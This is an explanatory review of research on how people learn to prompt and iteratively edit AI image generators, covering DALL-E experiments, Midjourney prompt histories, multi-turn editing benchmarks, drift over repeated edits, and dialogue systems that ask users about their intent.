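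Longer prompts brought no clear benefit on DALL-E 2, since a difference of 0.0020 could easily be chance, so DALL-E 2 users weren't making a mistake by writing less. Detail only helps if the model can use it, so a habit learned on one model may be useless on another.

"About half" is a loose estimate, though the evidence that people adapted is fairly good. The p-value for the prompts' contribution (0.024) implies a 95% interval from roughly 0.001 to 0.015, or from almost none of the gain to almost all of it. The prompts' share was 45% when the team used DreamSim and 56% when it rescaled the scores for each target and attempt. The team had listed this analysis as exploratory.

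Why would a better model lead people to write better prompts? The team's theory is that effort becomes more worthwhile. It describes quality as

Q = 1 − e^(−θsx)

where θ is the model's capability, s is the user's skill and x is effort. If each unit of effort costs k, the best choice for the user is

x* = ln(θs/k) / (θs)

But this formula often implies the opposite of what the team concluded. With s = 1 and k = 0.01, doubling θ from 0.5 to 1 lowers the optimal effort from 7.8 to 4.6, because users of the better model can get close to a perfect copy with less work. The longer prompts are good evidence that people put in more effort with DALL-E 3, but the theory doesn't explain why. Perhaps people write more when they see that the model follows what they wrote.

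### Who adapts

The switch to DALL-E 3 helped weaker performers more than stronger ones. The gain from changed prompts didn't vary significantly with skill, and the team concluded that people at all levels adapt. That is plausible, but adapting prompts may well help weaker performers more, too. The estimated gain from prompts changed by −0.000056 per step in rank, almost the same as the −0.000059 for the gain from the new model. Only the model estimate was statistically significant, because its margin of error was half as large.

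Earlier experience with generative AI didn't seem to help. Participants who reported using it often did worse on average than those who used it little, and frequent programmers did worse than people who seldom programmed. People who said their jobs required critical thinking tended to do better. These are correlations based on self-reported data, so they don't show that experience is harmful. They suggest that by the end of 2023, regular use of AI tools had taught people little that helped them copy a picture.

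### When the software changes the words

The third group used DALL-E 3 without knowing that GPT-4 was automatically rewriting their prompts. They beat DALL-E 2 users by only 0.0069, which is the source of the 58% loss mentioned earlier (95% interval 40% to 76%). The team read the rewritten prompts and found that GPT-4 had often added irrelevant details or slightly changed the meaning.

The harm from rewriting may have been greater than measured, because some prompts in the comparison group were rewritten too. OpenAI offered no way to turn rewriting off, so the team put a hidden instruction before each prompt telling GPT-4 not to change it. GPT-4 still altered 59% of the prompts, though less heavily.

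People who aren't trying to copy a particular picture may welcome some of the additions, but hidden rewriting could still make it harder for them to learn. If the secretary changes "green" to "dark green" and the rewriter also adds a misty valley, the secretary may struggle to tell what "dark" changed. The experiment didn't test this directly, but the two DALL-E 3 groups wrote prompts of similar length, so rewriting didn't stop people from adding detail.

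### How people revise

Outside experiments, most people hardly revise their prompts. For *Human Learning by Model Feedback*, Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2023) collected prompts from a public Midjourney channel for newcomers between January and March 2023. They sorted the prompts into 107,051 threads, each meant to contain one user's attempts at one picture. The average thread had 1.58 prompts. About 6% had four or more, and only 645 had at least ten. Few of these users therefore persisted as long as participants in the experiments that required five or ten attempts.

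Some of the threads may be short because of how the prompts were grouped. A program put two consecutive prompts in the same thread if one contained the other, or if they shared more than 30% of their combined vocabulary. If a person started over with new words but still had the same picture in mind, the program would have counted the new prompt as the start of another thread.

In the 645 long threads, the prompts consistently got longer, with longer sentences and more repeated words. They also contained a growing share of what the team calls magic words, such as "8K" and "highly detailed", which were popular with users but add nothing to the scene. The wording also became more predictable to the language model GPT-2, as measured by a fall in perplexity.

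Don-Yehiya and colleagues suggest that prompts may get longer because people look at a picture, notice what they forgot to mention and add it. Users may also drift towards language that gets good pictures out of Midjourney, which would explain the magic words. The team found signs of both but didn't try to measure how much each contributed. Since the channel was public, users could also have picked up phrases from one another.

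The second explanation is a problem for anyone who wants to train models on what users write. Someone who wrote a successful prompt may have learned to phrase it that way for Midjourney, even if it looks like a natural description of what they wanted. Training on such prompts could make the next model even more dependent on the same phrases.

It isn't clear whether the longer prompts brought people closer to what they wanted, because their intentions are unknown. The best available sign of satisfaction is a user's request to enlarge a picture. Prompts that led to such a request averaged 16.7 words, compared with 14.8 for the others. A classifier given only the wording could tell the two groups apart 58% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing, so wording mattered but explained little of what people liked.

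The team also reports that short prompts grew and long ones shrank until both were about the same length. This is weaker evidence of an ideal length than it seems, because the team grouped threads by whether the last prompt was longer than the first, and threads that end up longer tend to have started short by chance alone.

The prompts of *ArtWhisperer* players did not similarly converge in content. Different players reached high scores on the same target with very different prompts, and their last prompts were about as varied as their first. Each player mostly made small changes to their initial prompt, even when it scored poorly. People can pick up the same habits of length and style and still describe a picture in their own way, so the two findings are compatible.

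Small changes to a prompt often work well. In the DALL-E experiment, people who kept more of their previous prompt did better overall. Small changes worked best after a good picture, but after a poor one, moderate changes worked better than either tiny corrections or a completely new description. *ArtWhisperer* players who stuck to a bad first prompt therefore probably changed it too little.

People also treat a lucky picture as a sign that their prompt was good. The DALL-E team generated many pictures from each prompt, so it could tell whether the one a participant saw was better or worse than usual for that prompt. After a lucky picture, participants wrote longer prompts and were more likely to keep their previous wording. Their next attempt also tended to be better than after an unlucky picture, perhaps because the lucky one encouraged them to refine the prompt rather than replace it.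 The effect didn't last, and luck on the first picture made no consistent difference to the whole session.

Bad luck presumably has the opposite effect. If the secretary writes a good prompt and gets an unusually poor icon, the natural reaction is to change the words. The secretary would have to run the same prompt again to find out that the words were fine, and few people would think to do that.

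### Why learning doesn't make progress reliable

The encouraging result of the DALL-E experiment is consistent with the discouraging result of the copying test. An experiment with nearly 1,900 people can detect an average gain much smaller than the variation between one person's attempts. People do write better prompts as they go, but the improvement is small enough that when one person is working toward one goal, the next picture may easily be worse.

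The two studies also make different comparisons. Half of the advantage that people using DALL-E 3 had over people using DALL-E 2 came from adapting their prompts to the model, but that doesn't mean that someone using DALL-E 3 makes steady progress. In the copying test, people got closer to their goals with DALL-E 3 than with DALL-E 2, yet the fifth picture was better than the first about equally often with both models, 58% and 60% of the time.

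Better prompts also help only if the model follows them, and the misalignment scores in the copying test suggest that the models often didn't.

Users could probably do more with the feedback they get. In *ArtWhisperer*, GPT-4 played the game with the same pictures and scores that people received. It kept improving for about fifteen rounds, and in every category of image it reached a good score at least as quickly as people did. It also made better use of feedback than people, even when the analysis controlled for the quality of its first prompts. An early version of Gemini, which Google had not trained for long conversations, didn't improve at all. The human players may have done worse than GPT-4 as much from lack of patience as from lack of understanding, because they were unpaid and spent a median of 18 seconds on each prompt.

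People can also improve on a machine's description. Xie and Chen, in *Enhancing AI Image-Generation*, gave 11 people AI-written captions of 12 artworks and asked them to edit the captions until Stable Diffusion XL came closer to the originals. Raters preferred the picture from the edited caption for 9 of the 12. A result this good or better would occur by chance about 7% of the time, and participants could revise their captions after seeing the output, which gave them extra chances to get a good image. They also had backgrounds in design or AI-generated art, so the study is little evidence about non-expert users.

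### Corrections from a chat model in 2026

*The Image Reconstruction Game* (Hakimov, D'Agostini and colleagues, June 2026) tests what happens when a chat model gives the instructions and the image model can build on its previous picture. The chat model, called the "describer", describes a target image. The image model, called the "generator", draws a picture from that description without ever seeing the target. The describer then compares the picture with the target and asks for corrections, which the generator receives along with its last picture and all the earlier instructions. The game ends after ten turns, or sooner if the describer accepts the picture.

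The team tried two describers, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 and the open model Qwen3-VL, with two generators, GPT-Image-1.5 and a Gemini 3.1 version of Google's Nano Banana. Most of the 140 targets were charts, graphs and geometric figures, which require more precision than an everyday image such as a party invitation. The rest were photographs.

Three AI judges scored the final pictures from 0 to 10. GPT-5.2 with Google's generator did best, at 7.7 to 8.3 depending on the judge, and Qwen3-VL with OpenAI's did worst, at 6.7 to 7.3. Overall, the choice of generator made about as much difference as the choice of describer, so the averages don't really support Hakimov and colleagues' conclusion that the describer matters most. GPT-5.2 outscored Qwen3-VL by 0.7 to 1.1 points with Google's generator and by at most 0.4 with OpenAI's.

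Qwen3-VL usually accepted the first picture, much as most Midjourney users stopped after one or two prompts. GPT-5.2 continued past the first picture and gave more specific corrections, including positions, numbers and even coordinates. It also confirmed what was already right, while Qwen3-VL mostly mentioned colours and shapes.

Those corrections helped more often with Google's generator than with OpenAI's GPT-Image-1.5. With Google's, the judges scored the last picture above the first in 30% of games and below it in 10%. With OpenAI's, they scored it higher in 18% and lower in 32%. In the remaining games, the score stayed the same or the describer stopped after one picture. Even a tireless user who could see the target and describe every error would thus have ended with a worse picture about a third of the time with GPT-Image-1.5, which suggests that users' lack of skill isn't the only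 reason progress is unreliable.

These percentages are rough because the AI judges were not very good at the task. Members of the research team also rated the games between GPT-5.2 and GPT-Image-1.5, and the best AI judge agreed with them only 61% of the time on whether the first or last picture was closer to the target. The human raters didn't agree closely with one another either, and they gave lower scores than the AI judges did.

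The team also varied how much GPT-5.2 could write per turn when it worked with GPT-Image-1.5. The last picture beat the first in 64% of games with a limit of 10 tokens (a handful of words), 43% with 50 tokens and 18% with 200. But the final pictures were best with the longest descriptions. A short first description produces a bare picture that is easy to improve, while a long one gets more right at the start, so later turns can spoil more of it. A user who starts with a few words may therefore see more progress than one who starts with a detailed description, but still end up with a worse picture.

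## Changing one part of an image and keeping the rest

Adjustability is how easily a user can change a chosen part of an image while the rest stays the same. Keeping the rest the same is often harder than making the change. In the reconstruction game, GPT-Image-1.5 often produced a worse picture even after detailed corrections from GPT-5.2.

Suppose the hiking club's secretary now has a nearly right icon of a walker in front of three trees, and types "the same, but with a red hat". A model that generates a new image redraws every pixel, while someone with a drawing program would repaint only a small patch.

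Fixing the seed doesn't prevent this. The starting noise is the same, but the network uses the prompt's vectors at every step, and adding words also changes the vectors of the old words. The first step therefore removes slightly different noise, so the second step starts from a slightly different picture, and the difference grows. Since the early steps set the layout, the walker may turn round or a tree may move. This may be one reason a choice of seeds didn't help people in the copying test.

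An editing model starts from the existing picture but still has to infer what to change and what to keep. The secretary's request gives no size or shape for the hat and doesn't mention the trees. Freezing every pixel outside the hat wouldn't always work, because a hat can cast a shadow on the face. An edit for "Make it winter" should change nearly every pixel but still show the same walker.

Editing models can change too much of an image or too little. *Omni IIE Bench* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested eight of them. One, MGIE, had the second-best score for preserving backgrounds in single edits because it returned pictures almost identical to the originals. It fully carried out only 7% of the instructions.

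### Reusing the attention of the first picture

Prompt-to-Prompt, a method from 2022, makes a second picture resemble the first by reusing the first picture's attention shares, the numbers that set how much each word influences each patch. The software generates the first picture from "a walker in front of three trees" and records the shares at every step. It then starts again from the same noise with "a walker with a red hat in front of three trees". It uses the recorded shares for the words that both prompts contain and computes new ones for "red hat". The word "trees" influences the same patches as before, so the trees stay in place. If the user swaps one word for another, such as "boot" for "sandal", the software applies the old word's shares to the new word.

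The software can reuse the recorded shares for all the steps or only the early ones. Reusing them for more steps keeps the layout closer to the original but allows less change. The method is poorly suited to making the walker sit down, because the recorded shares describe a standing figure.

The user must also write two full prompts with nearly the same wording. An uploaded photograph has no recorded noise or shares, so the software must first estimate what noise would have produced it. Zhao, Zhuo and Elhoseiny note in *On-Policy Self-Distillation for Multi-Turn Image Editing* (2026) that early methods of this kind often struggled with complex and varied instructions.

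### Learning from before-and-after pictures

InstructPix2Pix, from 2023, let people edit a picture by typing an instruction such as "give him a red hat", without describing the whole picture. Its developers generated more than 450,000 training examples, each made up of a picture, an instruction and the edited picture. A language model wrote the instructions and the captions for the original and edited pictures. Stable Diffusion drew both pictures from those captions, using Prompt-to-Prompt to keep the layout the same. InstructPix2Pix learned to produce the edited picture from the original and the instruction.

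The model learns what to leave alone from what stayed the same in pairs of before-and-after training images, not from an explicit rule. If those pairs include unintended changes, the model learns to make unintended changes of its own.

InstructPix2Pix also extended the guidance formula, with one weight for the original picture and another for the instruction:

guided estimate = ε(∅, ∅) + w_I × [ε(I, ∅) − ε(∅, ∅)] + w_T × [ε(I, c) − ε(I, ∅)]

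Here, I is the original picture, c is the instruction, and ∅ means the software has left that input blank. Raising w_I keeps the result closer to the original, and raising w_T strengthens the edit. If the hat doesn't appear, a higher w_T may produce it, but it may also change the trees. Someone typing into a chat window usually doesn't have these settings and can only rephrase the request.

Later models use the same kind of training with more and better examples. In *Omni IIE Bench*, InstructPix2Pix fully carried out 32% of single edits, while Qwen-Image-Edit carried out 74%.

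### Editing within a conversation

Some requests make sense only to a system that has the earlier messages or pictures. *MTEdit* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) calls editing "step-wise" when the model needs only the latest picture and the current instruction, and "context-aware" when it also needs the history. A user may set a rule for all later edits, for example that everything new should be silver. They may also refer back to something added earlier, or type a very short request such as "a bit longer". The secretary's "simpler, and green" is close to that last kind.

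A conversation can also give the model access to the original picture after several edits. Zhao and colleagues tested this with VINCIE, an editing model trained on video. VINCIE completed 47% of ten-edit sessions without a failure when it had the full history, but only 9% when it had just the latest picture. Its developers designed it to use the full history, so other models might lose less without it, but access to the unedited original seems very useful.

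### Masks and reference images

A mask marks the part of the picture that may change. In its strictest form, the software combines two pictures pixel by pixel:

result = M × edited picture + (1 − M) × original picture

The mask M is 1 inside the marked area and 0 outside it, so nothing outside can change. Midjourney promises that editing a marked area will leave the rest of the image unchanged.

OpenAI's masks are looser, since the company says its image models use them as guidance and may not follow their exact shape. According to OpenAI's developer reference, the mask must be a PNG file under 4 megabytes, with the same dimensions as the picture and transparent areas where the edit should go. Developers can instead supply a "markup", a transparent layer laid over the picture to guide the edit.

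Ordinary users don't have to prepare such files if an app gives them a brush, but they still have to judge where the edit should end. If the secretary marks only the top of the walker's head, the hat may have no room for a brim. A larger mark may include part of a tree, which the model can then redraw. Shadows and reflections may fall outside the marked area. A mask is also little help with a request like "make it winter", which affects most of the image.

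Reference images help with things that are easier to show than to describe, such as the green on the club's old sign. They can also bring particular objects into a new picture. One of OpenAI's examples for developers uses photographs of four bath and scent products to make a picture of a single gift basket. But the user needs a suitable photograph and usually has to explain what to take from it, since a photo of the sign also shows the lettering and perhaps some rust.

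### How errors build up

When each edit starts from the previous result, the sequence of pictures follows

I_k = G(I_{k−1}, c_k)

where I_0 is the original picture, c_k is the k-th instruction and G is the editing model. An unrequested change in the first edit becomes part of the input to the second. The model can't tell that change from something the secretary wanted.

Errors appear even when nobody asks for a change. Zhao and colleagues repeatedly instructed editing models to "make everything unchanged", and the pictures drifted a little further each time. In *ACEdit*, Dorfman, Goren and colleagues (2026) made five edits to a picture of an animal and followed each with two requests to keep the image as it was. Over the 15 turns, the open model FLUX.2 Klein gradually lost the fine texture of the fur and shifted the colours strongly.

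Both teams trace this to training. Editing models are trained on clean pictures, but from the second edit on they receive their own output, which has small flaws. They haven't been trained to remove those flaws, and because they have been heavily trained to preserve whatever the instruction doesn't mention, they preserve the flaws too.

*Omni IIE Bench* found that all eight models it tested reproduced backgrounds less accurately in sessions of several edits than in single edits. Yang and colleagues compared each background with the one in a target picture using LPIPS, a measure of visual difference computed by neural networks, where lower scores mean more similar pictures. The average score rose from 0.38 for single edits to 0.48 for sessions of several edits. Qwen-Image-Edit's score rose from 0.33 to 0.39, and MGIE's from 0.29 to 0.58.

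The size of the increase is uncertain. The two tests used different pictures, and Google's Nano Banana made the targets, so its stray changes could add to the distance. The sessions were also fairly short, averaging 4.35 edits. But the distance increased for all eight models, which makes a real loss likely.

### The arithmetic of repeated edits

Suppose each edit succeeds with probability 0.9, whatever happened before. The chance that k edits in a row all succeed is 0.9^k, which gives

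0.9^5 ≈ 0.59 and 0.9^8 ≈ 0.43

An editor that succeeds on 90% of individual edits would complete a series of eight less than half the time. To complete all eight 90% of the time, it would need to succeed on about 98.7% of edits.

If the secretary notices every failed edit and retries it once from the last good picture, the chance of success per edit rises to 1 − 0.1² = 0.99, and the chance that all eight succeed rises to 92%. This only works for failures the secretary notices.

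The calculation also assumes that the edits are independent, and they aren't. Zhao and colleagues' test, LME-Bench, illustrates this with 100 sessions of ten edits each. In each session, six edits change one object or area and four change the whole picture. In one, the user asks for a picture of a dog to be repainted in oils, then changes the wall to sage green, asks for an anime style, adds a ball, cools the colours, makes the dog lie down, and so on.

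GPT-4o scored every edit from 0 to 10 for following the instruction and for consistency with the previous picture. An edit needed at least 7 on both to pass. A session counted as successful up to a given turn only if every edit so far had passed. A session counted as collapsed after two consecutive pictures with damage such as colour speckle or melted shapes.

| Model | All of first 3 edits succeeded | All of first 5 | All 10 | Collapsed by turn 10 |
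|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-Image-1 | 82% | 48% | 1% | 69% |
| GPT Image 2 | 100% | 98% | 96% | 0% |
| Nano Banana | 67% | 66% | 56% | 0% |
| Nano Banana Pro | 100% | 100% | 91% | 0% |
| Qwen-Image-Edit-2511 | 98% | 43% | 3% | 55% |
| FireRed-Image-Edit | 95% | 57% | 15% | 61% |
| FLUX.2-klein-base | 92% | 52% | 12% | 25% |

Qwen-Image-Edit-2511 completed the first three edits in 98% of sessions but all ten in only 3%. If later edits had been as reliable and independent of earlier ones, it would have completed all ten in about 93%. That estimate was far too high, presumably because damage from the early edits made the later ones harder.

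The same forecast is too low for the 2025 version of Nano Banana. Its 67% over three edits would imply 26% over ten, but the actual figure was 56%. Zhao and colleagues explain that it mostly failed at changes to the whole picture, which tend to come early in these sessions. Its pictures hardly ever degraded, so sessions in which those early changes succeeded usually went well afterwards.

Few people make ten edits to one picture. Most Midjourney newcomers in 2023 stopped after one or two prompts. People may persist longer when each request builds on the last, but the first three turns still matter more to most users than the tenth. The test is also harsher than ordinary use because nobody in it can undo a bad edit.

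### Eight edits, and rules that must last

Chen and colleagues built a second test, MTEdit-Bench. It includes 100 step-wise sessions of eight edits, 50 sessions of four edits in which an early rule must continue to hold, and 50 sessions of four edits with very short instructions, such as repeated requests to lengthen the stems of some flowers.

The table gives scores from 0 to 10, first for following instructions and then for keeping the content consistent. Once either score falls below 6, every later turn in that session scores zero. The team built its own model, Qwen-Image-MTEdit, from Qwen-Image-Edit-Causal.

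| Model | Step-wise, turn 1 | Step-wise, turn 8 | Lasting rule, turn 4 | Short requests, turn 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nano Banana Pro | 9.75 / 9.79 | 8.83 / 7.51 | 8.02 / 7.78 | 6.42 / 7.08 |
| Nano Banana 2 | 9.65 / 9.58 | 7.99 / 6.80 | 7.64 / 7.46 | 6.38 / 6.50 |
| GPT Image 2 | 9.02 / 8.72 | 7.11 / 5.81 | 7.82 / 7.72 | 7.72 / 8.20 |
| Qwen-Image-MTEdit | 9.74 / 9.54 | 7.45 / 6.42 | 8.20 / 8.32 | 7.48 / 8.12 |
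| Qwen-Image-Edit-Causal | 8.89 / 9.21 | 3.17 / 2.41 | not tested | not tested |

The zeros pull the averages below the score of a typical surviving picture. Since no score can exceed 10, GPT Image 2's average instruction score of 7.11 means that at least 71% of its sessions reached the eighth edit without an earlier failure, compared with at least 88% for Nano Banana Pro.

The results for short requests are the most worrying for non-expert users. After four step-wise edits with fuller instructions, Nano Banana Pro scored 9.53 for following them, but only 6.42 after four edits with short ones. GPT Image 2 dropped much less, from 8.62 to 7.72. The comparison is rough because the judge used somewhat different criteria for the two parts, but it suggests that requests like "a bit more" are risky, and people who lack the words for what they want are likely to type them.

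Models also got worse at following lasting rules over just four turns. GPT Image 2's score for following instructions fell from 9.36 to 7.82, while the score of BAGEL, a weaker open model, fell from 7.90 to 3.00. In one example, some models stopped applying a rule that objects should be silver.

#### Why the two tests disagree

GPT Image 2 looks almost perfect in LME-Bench and mediocre in MTEdit-Bench. One likely reason is that the judges compared its results with different pictures. In LME-Bench, GPT-4o compared each result with the picture just before it, so a tree could shrink slightly at every turn and never fail the test. In MTEdit-Bench, the judge compared each result with the original, taking into account all the instructions so far, so gradual changes added up. The MTEdit-Bench comparison is closer to what the secretary cares about.

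The judges were also different AI models, GPT-4o in one case and Qwen 3.5 Plus in the other. GPT-4o ranked an OpenAI model first, and Qwen 3.5 Plus ranked a Qwen-based model ahead of OpenAI's on step-wise edits. That could be coincidence, and GPT-4o also gave another OpenAI model, GPT-Image-1, the lowest ten-turn score in the table.

Chen and colleagues found that their scores and people's ratings ranked the models in much the same order, with correlations of 0.82 to 0.92, where 1 means an identical order. Yang and colleagues also found correlations above 0.85 for their measures. These results support the model rankings, but a judge can rank models correctly and still be wrong about many individual edits, as the AI judges in the reconstruction game often were.

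### Teaching models to edit their own output

The simplest repair, a method called Emu Edit, requires no training. It finds the pixels that an edit barely changed and restores them from the previous picture. In LME-Bench, the method raised Qwen-Image-Edit-2511's ten-turn success from 3% to 13% and cut its collapses from 55% to 30%, but it didn't raise ten-turn success for the other two open models. It can't do much when the user wants a new style or new lighting, because then most pixels should change.

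Zhao and colleagues propose a training method that gives a model practice with flawed pictures. They start with a clean picture and have the model copy it several times, which adds the model's own errors. The model, called the student, then receives the damaged copy and a real instruction. A frozen version of the same model, called the teacher, receives the clean original and the same instruction. Training reduces the difference between their predictions:

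loss = ‖v_student(x, damaged copy, c) − v_teacher(x, clean original, c)‖²

Here x is the noisy picture at the current step, c is the instruction, and v is the model's prediction of how to turn the noise into a picture. The student learns to edit the damaged copy as if it were clean. Other examples train it to leave the damaged copy as it is, which makes it less likely to add new errors.

The method used only about 2,000 pictures with instructions. It raised ten-turn success from 3% to 44% for Qwen-Image-Edit-2511, from 15% to 52% for FireRed-Image-Edit and from 12% to 38% for FLUX.2-klein-base. The collapse rate fell to between 2% and 4%. In an older test with five edits per session, success roughly doubled for Qwen-Image-Edit-2511 and rose from 40% to 69% for FireRed-Image-Edit, but stayed at 49% for FLUX.2-klein-base.

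Some of the gain may come from fitting GPT-4o's preferences, because GPT-4o both decided when an improved student should replace the teacher during training and scored the final test. Without those replacements, Qwen-Image-Edit-2511 reached 19% instead of 44%. Its collapses still fell from 55% to 6%, so GPT-4o's choices seem to have contributed little to preventing visible decay.

Without practice at keeping pictures unchanged, the model's ten-turn success rose slightly, to 49%, but it changed more things nobody had mentioned, and its score on a separate test of single edits dropped from 4.49 to 3.88. A high session score evidently doesn't guarantee that the model will leave the rest of the picture alone.

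Dorfman and colleagues use similar student and teacher models, but their student makes ten real edits in a row, which is closer to actual use than repeated copying. The teacher always gets the original picture and a single request that combines all the instructions so far. Training took about 4.4 hours on one NVIDIA B200 chip, and the team reports much less degradation over long sessions. A possible weakness is that the teacher has to judge up to ten changes at once, and image models tend to miss more requirements as requests get longer.

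*AnchorEdit* (2026) describes a model that has a memory for earlier turns and was trained on its own output. It succeeded in 52.9% of cases on its developers' own test, compared with 34.1% for VINCIE. On the older five-edit test, its lead at the last turn was smaller (56.7% to 48.7%).

Chen and colleagues instead changed how the training examples are made. Developers usually create examples with many successive edits by having a commercial model edit its own results, which puts the accumulated errors into the training data. Chen and colleagues had the model draw four successive stages side by side on one large canvas, which they then cut into separate pictures. They made 500,000 sequences this way, averaging 5.38 edits each.

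Training on this collection raised Qwen-Image-Edit-Causal's score for following instructions at turn 8 from 3.17 to 7.45. Using canvases explains only part of that gain. The same model scored 5.06 when trained on just 10,000 sequences from canvases, and 4.26 when trained on 10,000 from ordinary successive edits. Training on long sequences of either kind helped, and much of the remaining gain presumably came from training on far more of them.

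### How far commercial editors have come

OpenAI's models improved greatly in about a year. GPT-Image-1, from 2025, completed 1% of LME-Bench sessions, and GPT Image 2, from April 2026, completed 96%. With 100 sessions, that difference is too large to be chance, though the difference between GPT Image 2 and Nano Banana Pro could be.

A change of settings may explain some of this. OpenAI's earlier models had an option for how strongly an edit should preserve the details of the input picture, and it defaulted to low. GPT Image 2 always processes input pictures at high fidelity. If Zhao and colleagues left the option at low, GPT-Image-1 may have been able to do better than 1%.

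Drift still occurs. While building their collection, Chen and colleagues ran 5,000 eight-edit sequences on commercial models and automatically rated each picture's quality from 0 to 5. GPT Image 2 fell from 4.28 after the first edit to 3.83 after the eighth, and Nano Banana 2 fell from 4.32 to 3.70. In one example, speckles appeared on the ground around a car by the fourth edit. The same models barely lost any quality in the eight-turn part of MTEdit-Bench. The reason for the difference is unclear, but the models may have had access to earlier pictures in MTEdit-Bench and only to the latest one in the 5,000 sequences.

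OpenAI has since released two more generations, which neither benchmark covers. It claimed that Images 2.5 better preserves details the prompt doesn't mention, and offered developers a slower version, Sunburst, for work that needs tighter control across edits. It also quoted a customer who praised the model for understanding what not to change. For Images 2.6, OpenAI promised greater precision and more consistent characters, products and brand details. The earlier progress makes these claims plausible, but OpenAI still warns in its documentation for the 2.5 models that they may have difficulty placing elements precisely when the layout matters.

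The secretary can probably add the hat and make two or three more changes in a current commercial editor without visibly degrading the image. Small unintended changes to the trees or lettering are a greater risk, because they are easy to miss when each picture looks so much like the last. Comparing the latest icon with a saved copy of the first good one would reveal more of them. The secretary could also return to that copy and ask for all the changes in one message, which avoids repeated editing but gives the model more to get right at once.

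## Whether users feel understood and in control

Comparing two icons side by side can show that a tree has moved, but not whether the hiking club's secretary feels the system understood the request. Feeling understood, feeling able to adjust the image, liking it and reaching the goal are separate outcomes, but studies often combine them into a single satisfaction score.

Users can feel understood, like an image, have control over it, or get the image they wanted without the other three being true. If the system asks whether a walking club walks in mountains or woodland, the club's secretary may feel understood, even if the answer is woodland and the next icon includes a mountain. The secretary may like a picture of a snowy peak at sunset that is no use to the club, or be able to move every tree and still not know what the icon should look like. Someone who gets the right icon on the eleventh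 try may put it down to luck and feel that the system ignored everything they wrote.

### How researchers measure each outcome

Researchers usually measure whether users feel a system understood their intent by asking them, after a session, how much they agree with certain statements. Wen and colleagues used a seven-point scale. One statement expressed disappointment with how the system had interpreted the user's input, which comes close to feeling misunderstood. Another said the user was unsure how, or whether, the system could produce an image closer to their intention, which is about whether the user can adjust the result. The answers can differ, since a user who feels misunderstood may still know how to correct the image.

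Researchers measure how much people like a picture by asking them to rate its looks or choose between pictures, or by using software trained to predict such ratings. They can check whether people reached a goal by giving them a target picture, as in the copying test. Without a target, only the user knows whether they got what they wanted, and many studies ask how satisfied the user is.

The answer can then mean almost anything. Li, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Optimizing Multi-Round Enhanced Training in Diffusion Models for Improved Preference Understanding*, define satisfaction as an overall assessment of response time, looks, how well the picture reflects the user's intent, and the number of rounds, each scored from 0 to 5. If the four parts count equally, then

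satisfaction = (speed + looks + intent + rounds) / 4

A picture that is quick to generate and attractive, but isn't what the user wanted, could score 5, 5, 1 and 5. Its average would be 4 out of 5, the same as a picture that scores 4 on everything.

Li and colleagues' comparison of their own system with six others suggests that the system with the best-looking images may not be the one that needs the fewest rounds or the one users prefer. They collected feedback from 2,706 users. DALL-E 3 had the highest automatic score for looks, at 3.5 out of 5 compared with 3.1 for their system, which uses Stable Diffusion 2.1, but it needed 13.7 rounds compared with 3.4. Users' preferences were much closer, with 508 wins for the new system and 463 for DALL-E 3. Li and colleagues attribute DALL-E 3's lower rank to its weaker grasp of intent and lower consistency. Because the gap in wins was so small, DALL-E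 3's better-looking images may have made up for much of that weakness.

### Systems that ask what the user meant

Overlapping teams of researchers, including Li and colleagues, have built a series of systems that refine pictures through dialogue, mostly for non-expert users. They call the approach co-adaptation because the system adapts to the user's feedback while the user refines the request.

*Reflective Human-Machine Co-adaptation for Enhanced Text-to-Image Generation Dialogue System* (Feng, He and colleagues, 2024) describes the basic design. The software merges everything the user has typed into one prompt, and Stable Diffusion 1.4 (2022) generates an image from it. Another model describes the image under seven headings, such as style, background and perspective, and the software uses CLIP to compare each description with the user's words. A poor match suggests that the detail came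 from the image model rather than the user, so the software picks one of the three worst-matching headings at random and asks about it. When someone typed only "cherry blossom tea", the system asked about the background. The next prompt included a wooden table, and later ones added a view from above and flowers floating on the tea.

In the main test, people answered these questions while looking at a target picture. Over four rounds, the CLIP similarity between the generated picture and the target rose from 0.726 to 0.802. Voters chose the full system's picture as the closest to the target 30.6% of the time, compared with 3% to 6% when a language model had rewritten the first prompt instead.

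That comparison favours dialogue, because the users could see the target and the language models had to infer what it looked like. It shows that giving a system more information about the goal works better than leaving it to infer the details, but not that the questions work better than letting people add details by themselves. Only five testers rated whether the dialogue brought them close to what they wanted.

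#### Twin-Co

*Twin Co-Adaptive Dialogue for Progressive Image Generation* (Wang, He and colleagues, 2025) presents a later system, Twin-Co. In training, it learns from pairs of pictures in which a person preferred one to the other, and from checks of each picture against its prompt. When someone uses it, GPT-4 turns the conversation so far into a new prompt, and a version of Stable Diffusion 1.4 draws a new picture.

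Twenty participants completed about 600 sessions, 30 each, and recorded their satisfaction at every round. Their sense that the system had captured their intent peaked around the third round. Four was the most common number of rounds needed for a satisfactory result, at 21.1% of cases. Wang and colleagues conclude that most users finished within a small number of rounds. That may be true, but that figure alone doesn't show it, because nearly four fifths of cases took some other number of rounds.

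Users' satisfaction kept rising after their sense of being understood had peaked. Satisfaction was 70% with two rounds, 85% with four, 87% with six and 88% with eight, while the time needed rose from 6 minutes to 12. Perhaps users could tell that the system was interpreting their requests correctly before it produced the picture they wanted.

The early peak could also occur because satisfied users stopped prompting. Suppose 60 of 100 users rate the system's understanding at 5 in the third round and the other 40 rate it at 3, for an average of 4.2. The 60 then stop because they have what they want. If the other 40 raise their rating to 3.5 in the fourth round, the average falls to 3.5, although nobody feels less understood.

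#### Ambiguous prompts

*Enhancing Intent Understanding for Ambiguous Prompts* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2025) presents a system that edits pictures much as Prompt-to-Prompt does. It can swap a word, add a phrase, or multiply one word's attention by a number between −2 and 2, which makes a sunflower, for example, more or less prominent.

A hundred users rated their satisfaction at 4.70 out of 5 with several rounds of dialogue and 3.02 with an alternative that He and colleagues call self-reflection. Self-reflection took 3.4 seconds on average, compared with 12.7 for dialogue, so the system was presumably revising the prompt by itself. Prompts from dialogue were rated only slightly more detailed (4.28 compared with 4.11) but much better suited to their purpose (4.82 compared with 3.30). This fits the idea that people need more help choosing the right details than adding many of them.

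### How far to trust these results

The general finding that people are more satisfied when they can tell a system what they meant than when the system infers it is plausible, but the exact figures are much less reliable.

All these researchers tested their own systems, mostly on image models from 2022. Weaker models have more room for improvement, so the same dialogue might help a current model less. Wang and colleagues don't report how they recruited their 20 participants or how they worded the questions about intent. Li and colleagues used a stronger design, in which users tried the models without knowing which was which. But the wins they list add up to 2,994, more than the number of users, so it isn't clear what one win represents.

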